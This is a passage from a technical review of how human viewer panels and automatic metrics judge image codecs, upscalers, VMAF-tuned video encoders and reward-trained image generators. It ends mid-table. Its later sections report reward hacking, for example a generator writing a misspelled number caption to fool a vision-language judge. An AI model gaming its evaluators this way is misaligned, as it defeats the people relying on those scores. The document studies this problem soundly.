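The most informative early panel for learned codecs tested a compression network called HiFiC. Mentzer, Toderici and colleagues (2020) trained it on squared error, LPIPS and an adversarial loss in *High-Fidelity Generative Image Compression*. Fourteen people made 4,876 comparisons on 20 photographs. Each time, they switched between two codecs' versions of a photograph, shown beside the original, and chose the version that looked closer to it. The researchers converted the choices to Elo ratings, a system used to rank chess players from their results against each other.

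Viewers rated HiFiC at 0.237 bits per pixel higher than BPG, a conventional format based on video compression, even when BPG used 0.504 bits per pixel. For a 12-megapixel photograph, those rates produce files of about 360 and 760 kilobytes. Viewers also rated HiFiC higher than a learned codec that was trained only on squared error and used 1.7 times as many bits. At a lower-quality setting of 0.120 bits per pixel, HiFiC received ratings similar to those of both other codecs when they used more than three times as many bits.

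Differences in network design could explain part of those gains. But Mentzer and colleagues also tested a version of HiFiC without the adversarial loss, and viewers preferred the full version at a similar bitrate. This is much stronger evidence about the effect of the training objective than the comparison with BPG. The codec that viewers preferred had relatively poor PSNR and MS-SSIM scores, and none of the metrics the researchers tried predicted the viewers' full ranking.

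However, more realism isn't always better. *Conditional Hallucinations for Image Compression* (2024) compared a new codec, which sets the weight on realism separately for each picture, with HiFiC and a codec trained for low distortion. At low bitrates, viewers preferred the new codec to both extremes. When every picture got the same weight, the new codec's rating fell almost to HiFiC's level. The right balance between realism and low distortion therefore seems to depend on the picture, and a single fixed loss cannot adjust for that.

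Viewers judge the entries in the Challenge on Learned Image Compression (CLIC), the main contest in this field. Its 2025 edition took place at the Picture Coding Symposium in Aachen, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Picture Coding Symposium (PCS 2025) Convenes in Aachen, Germany* (2025). Ballé announced in *This year* (2025) that entrants could also get a preliminary viewing test before the deadline, so they had some human feedback to tune against as well as automatic scores.

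The rules of a viewer panel can also skew its results. Colas Schretter, replying to Jona Ballé's 2024 announcement about the next contest, pointed out that CLIC 2022 had fixed only the total bitrate over its 30 test pictures. Two codecs could use very different numbers of bits on the same picture, so a viewer's choice might partly reflect how each codec had divided its bits among the pictures.

The largest recent panel comes from Apple. In *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression*, Tatwawadi, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested their own codec, PICO. An outside company recruited and screened the 610 participants, who made 74,925 comparisons against the originals. According to the appendix, viewers saw the pictures at twice their normal size by default, which makes small defects easier to spot.

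The best conventional codecs and JPEG AI, the first international standard for learned image compression, needed files 2.3 to 3 times as large as PICO's to match its rated quality. PICO's three closest competitors, including HiFiC, which was then six years old, needed files 20% to 40% larger. Tatwawadi and colleagues observe that codecs using adversarial losses or diffusion generally did much better than those using neither, such as JPEG AI. This agrees with HiFiC's more controlled comparison, but the codecs also differ in network design and training data, so the panel's ratings alone don't show that the objective accounts for the whole gap.

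Automatic metrics may hide part of that gap. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression*, asked 459 people to compare high-quality JPEG AI pictures. In many trials, the software enlarged the pictures, doubled their differences from the original and flickered between each picture and the original, so that people could rank barely visible defects. Most of the 15 metrics tested rated JPEG AI too favourably relative to five conventional codecs, possibly because they were not designed for the artifacts of learned codecs.

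CVVDP, the model of vision that scored optimized holograms inaccurately, had the best rank correlation with viewers' ratings across all six codecs, at 0.961. On the JPEG AI pictures alone, the correlation fell to 0.843. Even a metric that ranked every JPEG AI picture correctly could still be biased, scoring the whole group too high, which would mislead anyone using it to choose between codecs. The test used only five source images, so the size of the bias on other material is uncertain.

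### Sharp detail that is false

A codec or upscaler that has to produce realistic pictures must invent the detail it lacks, and at very low bitrates a codec lacks almost all of it. *CADC* (2026) tested a codec at 0.0076 bits per pixel on a standard set of 768 by 512 photographs, which leaves about 370 bytes per picture. When 25 viewers were asked which version was most consistent with the original, they picked the new codec in 58.5% of cases, against 29.0% and 12.5% for two rivals. The test only compared the three with each other, so the winner's pictures could still contain a lot of false detail.

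Viewers in such tests have little time to look for altered details. In *StableCodec* (2025), 30 people each viewed 24 screens in about three minutes on average, or 7.5 seconds per screen. Every screen showed an original and eight reconstructions. *VLIC* (2025) showed viewers random crops of its high-resolution photographs, and these will often leave out the sign or face that the codec has altered.

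Letters and faces are especially vulnerable because a small change can alter their meaning. Mentzer and colleagues found that HiFiC could make very small text look like another script, and that it left noise on small faces. They warned against using it for medical images or important documents. Tatwawadi and colleagues also found that training for realism made small text illegible. They fixed much of this by running a text detector during training. Where it found text, they penalized pixel errors heavily and reduced the adversarial loss. On about 100 pictures with small text, this halved the average pixel error in the text regions.

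The repair gives the codec a stricter objective for text than for texture. But it protects only what the detector recognizes, so a licence plate or a dial might need its own detector.

*Hallucination Score* (Ren et al., 2025) catalogues similar errors in super-resolution. One upscaler added feathers to a stone statue, and others distorted text or turned a face into a different person's. The paper calls these errors hallucinations and treats them as more serious the more they change the scene's meaning or look wrong. Blur alone does not count as a hallucination under this definition, and an image full of hallucinations can still be sharp and score well on a no-reference metric.

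Ren and colleagues measured the problem by giving GPT-4o the small input picture, the enlarged result and the original, and asking for a rating from 1 to 5. On 276 pictures that 11 people also rated, its ratings differed from the average human rating by about as much as individual people's ratings did. Across a larger set of pictures, its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with LPIPS and 0.02 with DISTS.

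Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, compared the metrics with human ratings. They enlarged 90 photographs with six generative systems and had 200 people rate how much content each result had lost, altered or invented. They told the raters to ignore differences that were only in sharpness or noise.

| Automatic measure | Rank correlation with human ratings of false detail |
|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.162 |
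| SSIM | 0.010 |
| LPIPS | 0.083 |
| DISTS | 0.066 |
| MUSIQ (no-reference) | −0.008 |
| Distance between CLIP features | 0.282 |
| Direct rating by a vision-language model | 0.497 |
| VHA | 0.618 |
| VHA+, a small network trained to imitate VHA | 0.659 |

LPIPS and DISTS, the best training targets in several of Ding and colleagues' tasks, are almost useless here. One likely reason is that they average over the picture. A letter 20 pixels square covers only 0.15% of a picture 512 pixels square, so the penalty for getting it wrong can be tiny compared with the total penalty for thousands of harmless differences in texture. MUSIQ doesn't use the original. Metrics with quite different designs therefore share a blind spot for false detail, and checking one against another would not reveal it.

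VHA works by asking a vision-language model questions about specific content. The model first writes questions and short answers about objects, text, colours, shapes and textures, some from the original x and some from the enlarged picture y. It then estimates how probable each answer is when it sees each of the two pictures. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the words in an answer, the score is roughly

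$$H=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{questions from }x}\big[\ell(x)-\ell(y)\big]+\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{questions from }y}\max\big(\ell(y)-\ell(x)-0.5,\;0\big)$$

This description leaves out a filter that drops questions whose answers have little support in the picture they came from. Suppose the original has a sign reading OPEN, and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9 from the original but 0.05 from the enlarged picture. For a one-word answer, the question adds ln(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9, to the first average. Questions from the original detect lost or altered content, and questions from the enlarged picture detect additions. Using both sets gave better agreement with people than either alone.

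The method can only find errors that the model's questions cover and that the model can detect, and Ryou and colleagues tested it on super-resolution, not on codecs. They also trained an upscaler using VHA+, which lowered the upscaler's VHA score and improved its image-quality scores. But VHA+ was trained to imitate VHA, so the lower VHA score is weak evidence that the pictures contain less false detail.

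### The scanners that changed numbers

The people in these studies could compare each result with the original and knew what to look for. Ordinary users usually have neither advantage. In July 2013, David Kriesel and colleagues scanned a construction plan on a Xerox WorkCentre and found that the copy labelled one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger one as 14. Text recognition was switched off, and Kriesel explains in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that the machine had put the wrong numbers into the picture itself.

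The cause was a compression method for scanned text. The software divides a page into small segments, such as individual characters, and groups the ones that look alike. It then stores one representative of each group and uses it in place of every member. If the matching test is too loose, a small 6 can be grouped with an 8, and the decoder replaces it with a sharp 8. The matching test acts as the judge here, and it misses the difference between the two digits. The method involved no training or optimization for realism, so this failure doesn't depend on neural networks.

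People had long overlooked the errors, though the fault was about eight years old and present in product lines with hundreds of thousands of machines in use. Kriesel's group noticed the first error only because the room sizes made no sense. They found another, a 65 that had become an 85, because the numbers in that table should have been in ascending order. Readers would have known to check the original if a digit had been blurred, but these digits looked correct.

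Xerox at first recommended a higher quality setting, but Kriesel reproduced the error with that setting too. The company then confirmed the fault and released patches that removed the pattern matching. In principle, it could have kept the pattern matching and used the lossless form of the method, which also stores the difference between each segment and its substitute so that the decoder can restore the original pixels. In March 2015, Germany's federal information security office banned the scanners' image format, JBIG2, for archiving.

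## VMAF in use: sharpening, contrast and the metric's revisions

Netflix developed VMAF to rate professionally made films and series after compression and changes of resolution, and released it as open-source software in 2016. Other companies then used it for games, virtual reality and home videos, and developers began tuning encoders to raise its scores. Because Netflix also published its reasons for changing the metric, this is an unusually well-documented case of an industry optimizing against a quality metric.

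### How VMAF measures detail

The original version, which Netflix now calls VMAF v0, computes six numbers for each frame. Four are values of visual information fidelity (VIF) at different scales, one comes from a detail loss metric (DLM), and one measures motion. A regression model converts the six numbers into a score. In a Netflix memo, *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, Li (2020) explained why both VIF and DLM reward added contrast.

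VIF treats the processing as a noisy channel between the original and the viewer. In each small area, it describes the processed picture D as the original C multiplied by a gain g, plus unrelated noise V. The best-fitting values are

$$g=\frac{\sigma_{CD}}{\sigma_C^2},\qquad \sigma_V^2=\sigma_D^2-g\,\sigma_{CD}$$

VIF is then the information about the original that reaches a viewer of the processed picture, divided by the information that reaches a viewer of the original:

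$$\mathrm{VIF}=\frac{\sum_i\log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{g_i^2\,v_i}{\sigma_{V,i}^2+\sigma_N^2}\right)}{\sum_i\log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{v_i}{\sigma_N^2}\right)}$$

Here v is the strength of the original's detail in area i, and σ_N² is the noise in the viewer's visual system. Compression usually blurs a picture, which makes g less than 1 and keeps VIF below 1.

Suppose instead that an editor multiplies every pixel by 1.5. The gain rises in proportion to the contrast, which is also why networks trained on VIF exaggerated contrast. Here g = 1.5. The variance of the processed picture becomes 2.25σ_C², so σ_V² = 2.25σ_C² − 1.5 × 1.5σ_C² = 0, and there is no noise to offset the gain. If v is ten times σ_N², the logarithm in the numerator is log₂ 23.5, or 4.55, and the one in the denominator is log₂ 11, or 3.46. VIF is therefore 1.32, while the original scores 1. The higher score is justified in a sense,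 because stronger contrast does lift faint detail above the viewer's own visual noise, but it doesn't show whether the picture looks better.

DLM works on wavelet coefficients, each of which measures the strength of detail of one size and direction at one place. It splits each coefficient T of the processed picture into a restored part R, which counts as surviving detail, and an additive impairment A. Normally R cannot exceed the original coefficient O, but DLM's designers made an exception for contrast enhancement. If the balance between vertical and horizontal detail at a given place is unchanged (within 1 degree, as an angle), DLM sets R equal to T.

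For example, suppose the vertical and horizontal coefficients are 10 and 6. Multiplying the contrast by 1.5 raises them to 15 and 9. Their balance is unchanged, so DLM counts all 15 units of vertical detail as restored. If only the vertical coefficient rises to 15, the angle shifts from 31 to 22 degrees, and DLM counts 10 units as restored and puts the other 5 into A. The final DLM value compares the total strength of R with that of O, after adjusting for the eye's sensitivity, so raising contrast uniformly can push it above 1. VMAF v0 leaves A out of the score.

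The regression model could only have learned from human ratings at what point extra contrast stops being an improvement. According to Netflix's model documentation, the training clips were ten-second excerpts from its catalogue, each at six resolutions and three encoding settings. This processing removes detail, so the ratings showed that keeping more detail is better. Nobody rated clips with more contrast than the original, so VMAF over-rewards contrast.

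### Encoders that sharpen first

Researchers at Moscow State University, who run annual codec comparisons, noticed that VMAF reacted to changes in contrast. In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019), Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues applied two ordinary editing operations to four videos before compressing them. Unsharp masking strengthens edges, and histogram equalization spreads the brightness values over more of the available range. They used a search program to choose the settings.

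On a time-lapse of a bay, mild sharpening raised the VMAF of one frame from 68.2 to 72.0, while SSIM fell only from 0.879 to 0.878. The two frames looked almost identical, though Zvezdakova and colleagues had no viewer panel. The effect depended on the video, and sharpening didn't help at all on footage of a running crowd. The team warned that competitors could use such changes to cheat in codec comparisons.

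In 2020, Google built a similar feature into libaom, an open-source encoder for the AV1 video format. The mode, called tune=vmaf, can sharpen the picture before compressing it. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021), a later Moscow State study, cites measurements by the libaom developers. Preprocessing reduced the bitrate needed for a given VMAF score by 37.9%, while using VMAF to decide how to allocate bits reduced it by only 4.7%. Most of the benefit thus came from changing the picture rather than from compressing it better.

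Li illustrated the problem with a single 352-by-288-pixel frame. VMAF normally caps scores at 100, but he turned the cap off to show the full effect. The last column shows the scores after a fix that removes the credit for added contrast.

| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF without enhancement gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram-equalized | 144.0 | 78.7 |
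| Compressed by libaom, ordinary mode | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed by libaom, tune=vmaf | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The original scores below 100 because the regression model doesn't guarantee a perfect score for a perfect copy, as Netflix explains in its FAQ. The Alliance for Open Media's libaom source code uses the constant 97.42773 as its baseline. A compressed frame that scores 104.8 has therefore scored higher than the picture it was made from. The usual limit would have reduced that score to 100, giving a user less reason to be suspicious.

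Sharpening raised the DLM component of VMAF to 1.07, while the VIF component stayed at or below 1 at every scale and fell to 0.76 at the finest. DLM's exception for contrast enhancement therefore seems to be responsible for the higher VMAF score. The tuned libaom encode also had a higher DLM than the ordinary encode (1.04 against 0.99) but a lower VIF at the finest scale (0.71 against 0.80). Histogram equalization raised DLM and all four VIF values, which helps explain its much larger gain.

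### The no-enhancement-gain model

Netflix's fix caps the local gain g in VIF at 1. In DLM, it prevents the restored part R from exceeding the original coefficient, even when the exception applies. Netflix released this version in July 2020 as VMAF NEG, for "no enhancement gain", and recommended it for comparing codecs.

Under NEG, the ordinary libaom encode beats the tuned one, which shows that the tuned encode's lead depended entirely on credit for contrast beyond the original's. No viewers rated these frames, so the reversal doesn't prove that the tuned encode looked worse.

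Li also tested NEG on two collections of rated videos with compression and scaling damage. Its scores were typically 1 to 3 points lower than VMAF's, but its correlation with viewers' ratings was practically the same. Streaming Learning Center's *When Metrics Don't Mislead* describes a more recent test that included neural codecs, in which both versions again reached correlations of around 0.9. Li reasonably took the unchanged correlation as evidence that the repair does no harm in ordinary use, but it also means that these collections, which contain no sharpened videos, could not have revealed the problem.

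### How far VMAF can rise and what viewers think

In the second Moscow State study, the researchers collected 618 full-HD videos, including professional footage, home videos and computer graphics. For each video, they tuned the settings of several preprocessing methods on the first ten frames to maximize VMAF. If a method did not raise the score, they kept the original video and recorded a gain of zero.

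The most effective method was contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalization (CLAHE), which stretches contrast separately in each part of the picture. It raised VMAF by a median of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%. An unaltered video already scores about 100, so gains this large are possible only without the usual cap at 100. Encoder developers typically work with lower scores, where the cap matters less. The gains persisted when the researchers compressed some of the videos at 2 to 10 megabits per second, and they usually grew with the bitrate.

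They then showed 114 people pairs of versions of six videos and asked which looked better. The originals won 58.3% of direct comparisons with processed versions, even though processing had raised VMAF by an average of 46%. The researchers conclude that people mostly couldn't tell the versions apart. However, 58.3% is an average over very different treatments, and people who saw a difference but disagreed about which version looked better would produce a similar figure.

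The change viewers liked most and the change they liked least raised VMAF by almost the same amount. Sharpening combined with a brightness adjustment raised it by 34.6% on average and came last with viewers. A tone-mapping method, which compresses the range of brightness much as a camera does with a high-contrast scene, raised it by 37.0% and came first, ahead of the original. CLAHE raised VMAF by 68.1% on the same six videos, and the researchers observed that quality generally fell when VMAF rose by more than 50%.

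NEG was less vulnerable to these methods, but not immune. In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, sharpening with a brightness adjustment raised NEG scores by 5.9% on average and 23.6% at most, and by more than 5% in 15 of 22 videos. This is probably because NEG limits the gain to 1, but compression lowers it below 1. If compression would reduce the gain in some area to 0.7, strengthening the contrast there by a factor of 1.4 beforehand brings it back to 0.98, and the whole improvement counts towards the NEG score. This may restore lost detail or just exploit the metric, depending on how the result looks. The researchers thought the NEG-tuned videos looked better than the VMAF-tuned ones, but they didn't test the NEG-tuned videos with a panel. According to AOMedia's commit log, the libaom developers added a tune=vmaf_neg mode, which also preprocesses the picture.

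### Fidelity or appeal

Netflix sees some value in VMAF's sensitivity to enhancement. Li points out that enhancement can make a video look better when used properly, and that VMAF can measure this improvement while PSNR and SSIM cannot. He also acknowledges that overdone enhancement raises VMAF scores too. The Broadcast Knowledge, a trade site, gives the example of an encoder that makes an overcast day slightly brighter and bluer. Viewers might well prefer this version, even though it is less like the source.

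If a film's director chose a flat, grey look for that scene, a streaming service that wants to deliver the director's picture should count the extra colour as an error. A company improving amateur phone videos, though, may want it. The tone-mapped videos in the Moscow test raise the same issue, since the panel judged which picture looked better, not which was more faithful. Codec comparisons also have a practical reason to prefer fidelity, because anyone can sharpen a video before encoding it, and rewarding sharpening therefore does little to measure how well the encoder compresses.

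In another example, Li stretched the contrast of the same frame without compressing it, and the measured quality depended heavily on the metric. The result scored 100, the maximum, on VMAF and 88.0 on NEG. Its SSIM was 0.987, close to perfect, but its PSNR was only 24.4 dB, which would indicate serious damage in a compressed picture.

This defence supports crediting some enhancement more strongly than it supports the way VMAF v0 credits it. A good measure of appeal would need ratings of pictures with too much contrast. NEG does not need those ratings because it treats the original's contrast as ideal. That rule is sensible for measuring fidelity, but it gives no credit for the tone mapping that viewers preferred.

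### Training codecs on NEG

A neural network can alter a picture in far more ways than preprocessing can. In *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training a learned codec directly on NEG. They chose NEG partly because it had correlated best with viewers' judgments of JPEG AI pictures in the panel by Jenadeleh and colleagues. A differentiable version of the metric, released in 2023, let them train the codec without a second network to imitate the metric.

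They took three existing image codecs and fine-tuned either the encoder or the decoder while keeping the other fixed. Encoder tuning raised NEG by 2 to 4 points and lowered PSNR by about 2 to 3 dB. Decoder tuning was much more destructive. The next table compares decoders tuned only on NEG with decoders tuned on a mixture of 80% NEG, 10% squared error and 10% MS-SSIM.

| Codec | Measure | Before tuning | NEG only | Mixture |
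|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020 | PSNR (dB) | 31.55 | 13.86 | 31.09 |
| | NEG | 79.78 | 85.10 | 81.82 |
| Mbt2018 | PSNR (dB) | 31.68 | 20.91 | 31.23 |
| | NEG | 78.75 | 82.03 | 81.15 |
| TCM | PSNR (dB) | 35.20 | 13.61 | 34.65 |
| | NEG | 87.23 | 89.88 | 88.95 |

A PSNR of 13.86 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 52 brightness levels out of 255, compared with about 7 before tuning. The Cheng2020 decoder covered its pictures with horizontal lines and ringing, and the other two added fine checkerboard patterns. An encoder is less able to add such patterns, because its output passes through a decoder that was trained to reproduce pictures accurately. Most of the damage came from the last few blocks of the decoder. In Cheng2020, tuning only the final block, which has about 10,000 parameters, reduced PSNR to 23.5 dB.

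For Mbt2018 and TCM, the mixture lowered the NEG score by less than 1 point and recovered 10 and 21 dB of PSNR, respectively. Most of the damage had therefore added almost nothing to the NEG score. NEG did not penalize the damage enough to prevent it, so a small weight on squared error and MS-SSIM was enough to do so.

One possible contributor is a uniform shift in brightness, which neither NEG nor VMAF detects. Adding 10 to every pixel changes no variance or covariance, so it doesn't affect VIF. It doesn't affect DLM either, because DLM uses only the wavelet coefficients that describe detail. The tuned TCM decoder lost more than 21 dB of PSNR, but its MS-SSIM fell only from 0.985 to 0.931, which would fit a large shift of this kind. The lines and checkerboards need a different explanation, which may be that v0 discards the part of the measurement that records additions to the picture. Fingscheidt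 and colleagues did not test either explanation.

They got their best results with different mixtures from the one in the table, giving squared error 20% of the weight when tuning encoders and 80% when tuning decoders. But they ranked the mixtures by the same three metrics that were in the training loss, and they inspected the pictures themselves. Their comparison shows that training on NEG alone is unsafe, but establishing which mixture people like best would take a viewer panel.

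### Colour and banding

VMAF v0 also misses damage to colour. *Perceptual Video Quality Prediction Emphasizing Chroma Distortions* (2020) points out that VMAF, like most metrics in practical use, uses only luma, the brightness channel of a video. An encoder could ruin the colours without lowering its VMAF score. Limiting the credit for contrast would not fix this, and neither would more human ratings, because the regression model receives no information about colour.

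Banding is harder to detect. It appears when an encoder stores a smooth gradient, such as an evening sky, with too few brightness levels, so that viewers see stripes. If an encoder rounds every brightness in the sky to the nearest multiple of 4, no pixel is off by more than 2 levels and PSNR is about 46 dB, which normally means a nearly perfect copy. Yet the edges of the stripes can be conspicuous because the sky has no other detail to hide them.

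In *CAMBI*, a paper from Netflix and Stanford, Tandon, Afonso and colleagues (2021) studied how encoding settings and dithering (adding faint noise to break up the bands) affect the visibility of banding. They then built an index that detects small, artificial steps in contrast at several scales. By default, the index needs no original video and examines one frame at a time, according to Netflix's software documentation, also titled *CAMBI*. In one of the paper's examples, a frame from a Netflix nature series, an AV1 encoder left visible bands in the sky around the sun. *CAMBI* notes that PSNR, SSIM and VMAF were not designed to identify banding.

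*Banding vs. Quality* (2022) then combined the two metrics. In a large viewing study, people rated videos with banding and videos with more familiar compression damage, and a simple weighted sum of VMAF and CAMBI fitted their ratings well enough. VMAF had lacked a measurement of banding, whereas the contrast problem arose because it gave too much weight to a measurement it already had.

A blind spot can also discourage developers from fixing a defect. *Banding prevention for AVM video codec* (Norkin, 2025) describes changes to an experimental codec that greatly reduced banding, both to the eye and according to an automatic banding metric. The changed codec needed 1.32% more bits to reach the same PSNR, so developers who accepted only changes that raised PSNR would have rejected it.

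### VMAF v1 and the latest encoder mode

In June 2026, Netflix released a new version that addresses several of these faults. In *VMAF v1*, Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that encoders guided by v0 tended to switch to a higher resolution too early at low bitrates. v0 scored compression damage above the softness of an enlarged low-resolution picture, although viewers could find the damage annoying. They attribute this partly to DLM, which detects lost detail but may overlook distracting additions such as blockiness.

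VMAF v1 therefore brings back the additive impairment measurement (AIM) that v0 had left out, and combines it with DLM in a weighted sum. This could also make the metric stricter about contrast. In the earlier example, where a coefficient of 10 rises to 15, the limit on enhancement gain leaves R at 10 and the other 5 units go into A. The v0 score leaves out those 5 units, but v1 can count them as damage through AIM.

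According to thenote.app's *VMAF v1*, a summary of Netflix's announcement, the new version also includes CAMBI for banding and a measure of colour damage based on an existing metric, SpEED-QA. NEG is now on by default to preserve creative intent, so Netflix has chosen to have the score reflect fidelity rather than appeal by default. Netflix also calibrated v1 to v0's scale so that users can interpret the scores in much the same way. It will take separate tests to show how well v1 holds up when developers optimize against it.

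Encoder developers still use sharpening. SVT-AV1's VMAF-tuning mode, TUNE-VMAF, arrived with version 4.2.0 in July 2026, a month after Netflix released v1. The mode targets a bitrate saving of about 15% at equal VMAF, with minimal loss of PSNR, according to AOMediaCodec's release notes, *SVT-AV1 v4.2.0* (2026). VideoHelp's *Complete Version history* (2026) lists further speed improvements to the mode in version 4.3.0 that November.

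In *Add and optimize TUNE-VMAF mode*, Khalilkhemakhem and PDX-Runner describe a mode in which the encoder applies unsharp masking only to the luma of each frame and adjusts the compression of colour to keep luma and colour in balance. It sharpens noisy frames less and limits the change at strong edges. These precautions make the mode gentler than the extreme settings in the Moscow study. But the 15% target is stated in VMAF, so most of it could be enhancement gain. Comparing the mode with ordinary encoding under NEG would give a first indication of whether it is, and a viewer panel could show whether people like the sharper picture.

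Many users will still give the mode full credit for sharpening. FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, still used the old v0.6.1 VMAF model by default in October 2026, according to the software company Fora Soft.

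## Image generators trained on learned preference scores

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. There is no original to compare the picture against, so developers have to rely on a reward model or another no-reference judge. They also can't limit the damage from a bad judge by adding a squared-error term to the loss, as codec developers can.

### Two ways to train on a score

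Most of these generators are diffusion models, which remove noise over a few dozen steps. If the judge is differentiable, its score can serve as a training loss, and the program backpropagates through the judge and the denoising steps. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) describes DRaFT, an early method of this kind. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saved memory by backpropagating through only the last two steps.

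Reinforcement learning needs only the score itself. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated each denoising step as a decision. Their program generates a batch of pictures, scores the finished ones and changes the parameters θ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

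Here c is the prompt, x_t is the noisy picture with t steps left, p is the probability the generator gave the step it took, and r is the finished picture's score. The update makes the steps behind high-scoring pictures more likely. In practice, the program first subtracts the prompt's average score from each picture's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If three pictures of a wolf score 5, 6 and 7, the steps behind the third become more likely, those behind the first become less likely, and the second has no effect. Training therefore depends on small differences between pictures made from the same prompt.

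### Writing the number into the picture

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, with several different rewards. When they rewarded large JPEG files, the pictures eventually became noise, which compresses badly. When they used a predictor of aesthetic quality, the generator's pictures of animals changed from photographs to artistic drawings. The pictures that people had rated highest in the predictor's training data were mostly artworks.

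In their best-known example, the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and the judge relied on LLaVA, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures). The generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Evidently, the misspelled caption could lead LLaVA to report six turtles.

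Black and colleagues knew of no general way to prevent this. For each method, they chose by hand the last saved version of the generator before its pictures began to deteriorate.

### What the common scorers respond to

*HPSv3++* (2026) traces how preference scorers developed. Many began as CLIP or a similar model trained to match images with text, and were then fitted to human judgments.

| Judge | How it works | Uses the prompt? |
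|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Linear formula on CLIP features, fitted to 176,000 human ratings | No |
| HPS, PickScore | Versions of CLIP tuned on people's choices between pictures | Yes |
| ImageReward | Version of BLIP, another picture-and-text model, tuned on human preferences | Yes |
| HPSv3 | Larger vision-language model trained on preferences | Yes |
| Grounding DINO | Object detector that looks for the requested objects | Yes |
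| ORM | Vision-language model tuned to judge whether the picture matches the prompt | Yes |

A preference score combines everything that may have influenced people's choices into one number, so attractive colours can make up for a missing object. An object detector responds to the object but not to the colours.

Even without any training, a single setting can raise several of these scores. At each step, a diffusion model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

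$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{without}}+\omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

Raising the guidance scale ω makes an image follow the prompt more closely, but too high a value produces garish colours and artifacts. In an example from *Guidance Matters* (2026), the HPS score of an image of an astronaut riding a horse rose from 31.45 at ω = 5.5 to 32.60 at ω = 20, even though the image's quality had started to degrade.

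The researchers also invented a guidance method to show how misleading such scores can be. On 3,200 prompts, HPS scored the method's pictures higher than those from ordinary guidance 67% of the time. When they raised the ordinary guidance to an equivalent strength, the figure fell to 47%, so the apparent improvement came from stronger guidance. A different method, designed to reduce oversaturation, won only 18% of HPS comparisons. The researchers note that people tend to like colourful pictures. HPS seems to have learned this real preference but to give it too much weight, much as VMAF did with contrast. However, the evidence that quality fell consists of example pictures, not panel ratings.

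Preference scorers also become less useful as training proceeds. *HPSv3++* found that a generator's pictures grew more alike during reinforcement learning, and the standard deviation of their HPSv3 scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82. If the training program divides the scores by their standard deviation, it magnifies the remaining differences, including any that are errors in the scorer.

### A judge of whole sets

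Fréchet inception distance (FID) scores a whole set of generated pictures at once. A recognition network computes features for the generated pictures and for a reference set of real ones, and FID compares the two sets' averages and covariances. For a single feature, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{FID}=(\mu_g-\mu_r)^2+(\sigma_g-\sigma_r)^2$$

where g stands for the generated set and r for the reference set. A lower value is better.

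FID can improve without the pictures getting better. Suppose an image feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference set, and a generator makes good but similar pictures with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its FID is 0.25. If the generator replaces some of them with malformed pictures whose features lie further out, the standard deviation can reach 1 while the average stays at 0, and FID falls to 0. FID also ignores prompts, so swapping pictures between prompts leaves it unchanged.

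FID can still serve as a check on preference scores because it works so differently. In *Guidance Matters*, two guidance methods that did well on most preference scores had worse FID than ordinary guidance.

### Different rewards, different kinds of drift

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of how each judge affects a generator. Reward hacking means raising an imperfect score at the expense of the real goal. The team trained Janus-Pro, an open model that can both interpret and generate pictures, on HPS, Grounding DINO and ORM separately, and on HPS and Grounding DINO together. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and the team tracked the pictures' scores on several other judges throughout.

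Each run raised the score it was trained on. The HPS run also raised the LAION aesthetic score, but its pictures matched their prompts less well and had vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. The run's scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps.

The models trained on Grounding DINO and ORM drifted the other way, towards simple scenes with the requested object in the middle and little else. Their prompt-matching scores rose, while HPS and aesthetic scores fell. Training on HPS and Grounding DINO together gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours were still oversaturated. A larger version of Janus-Pro showed similar trends.

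All four runs produced malformed objects, such as distorted tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. None of the rewards reliably penalizes these faults; for example, a detector that recognizes a bent racket as a racket gives it full credit.

The generator may have produced malformations from the start, so this doesn't prove that training caused them. Hong and colleagues measured artifacts with their own judge, and its scores did not meaningfully improve in any of the four runs. We would expect this if the reward had a blind spot, because training would not be pushed to fix a fault that the reward misses. The oversaturation is clearer evidence that optimization caused harm, because it appeared in the runs that rewarded it.

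Some researchers had suggested that reinforcement learning would be less likely to exploit the judge than backpropagating gradients through it. These runs all used reinforcement learning, so it is not a reliable safeguard. Newer scorers have not solved the problem either. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image from a generator trained on HPSv3 for 500 steps. The image scored highly and looked attractive but violated specific requirements in the prompt.

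### The 202 pairs

To test the judges directly, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but according to human labels only one had artifacts. A judge was correct if it gave the clean picture the higher score, and a tie counted as half correct.

| Judge | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
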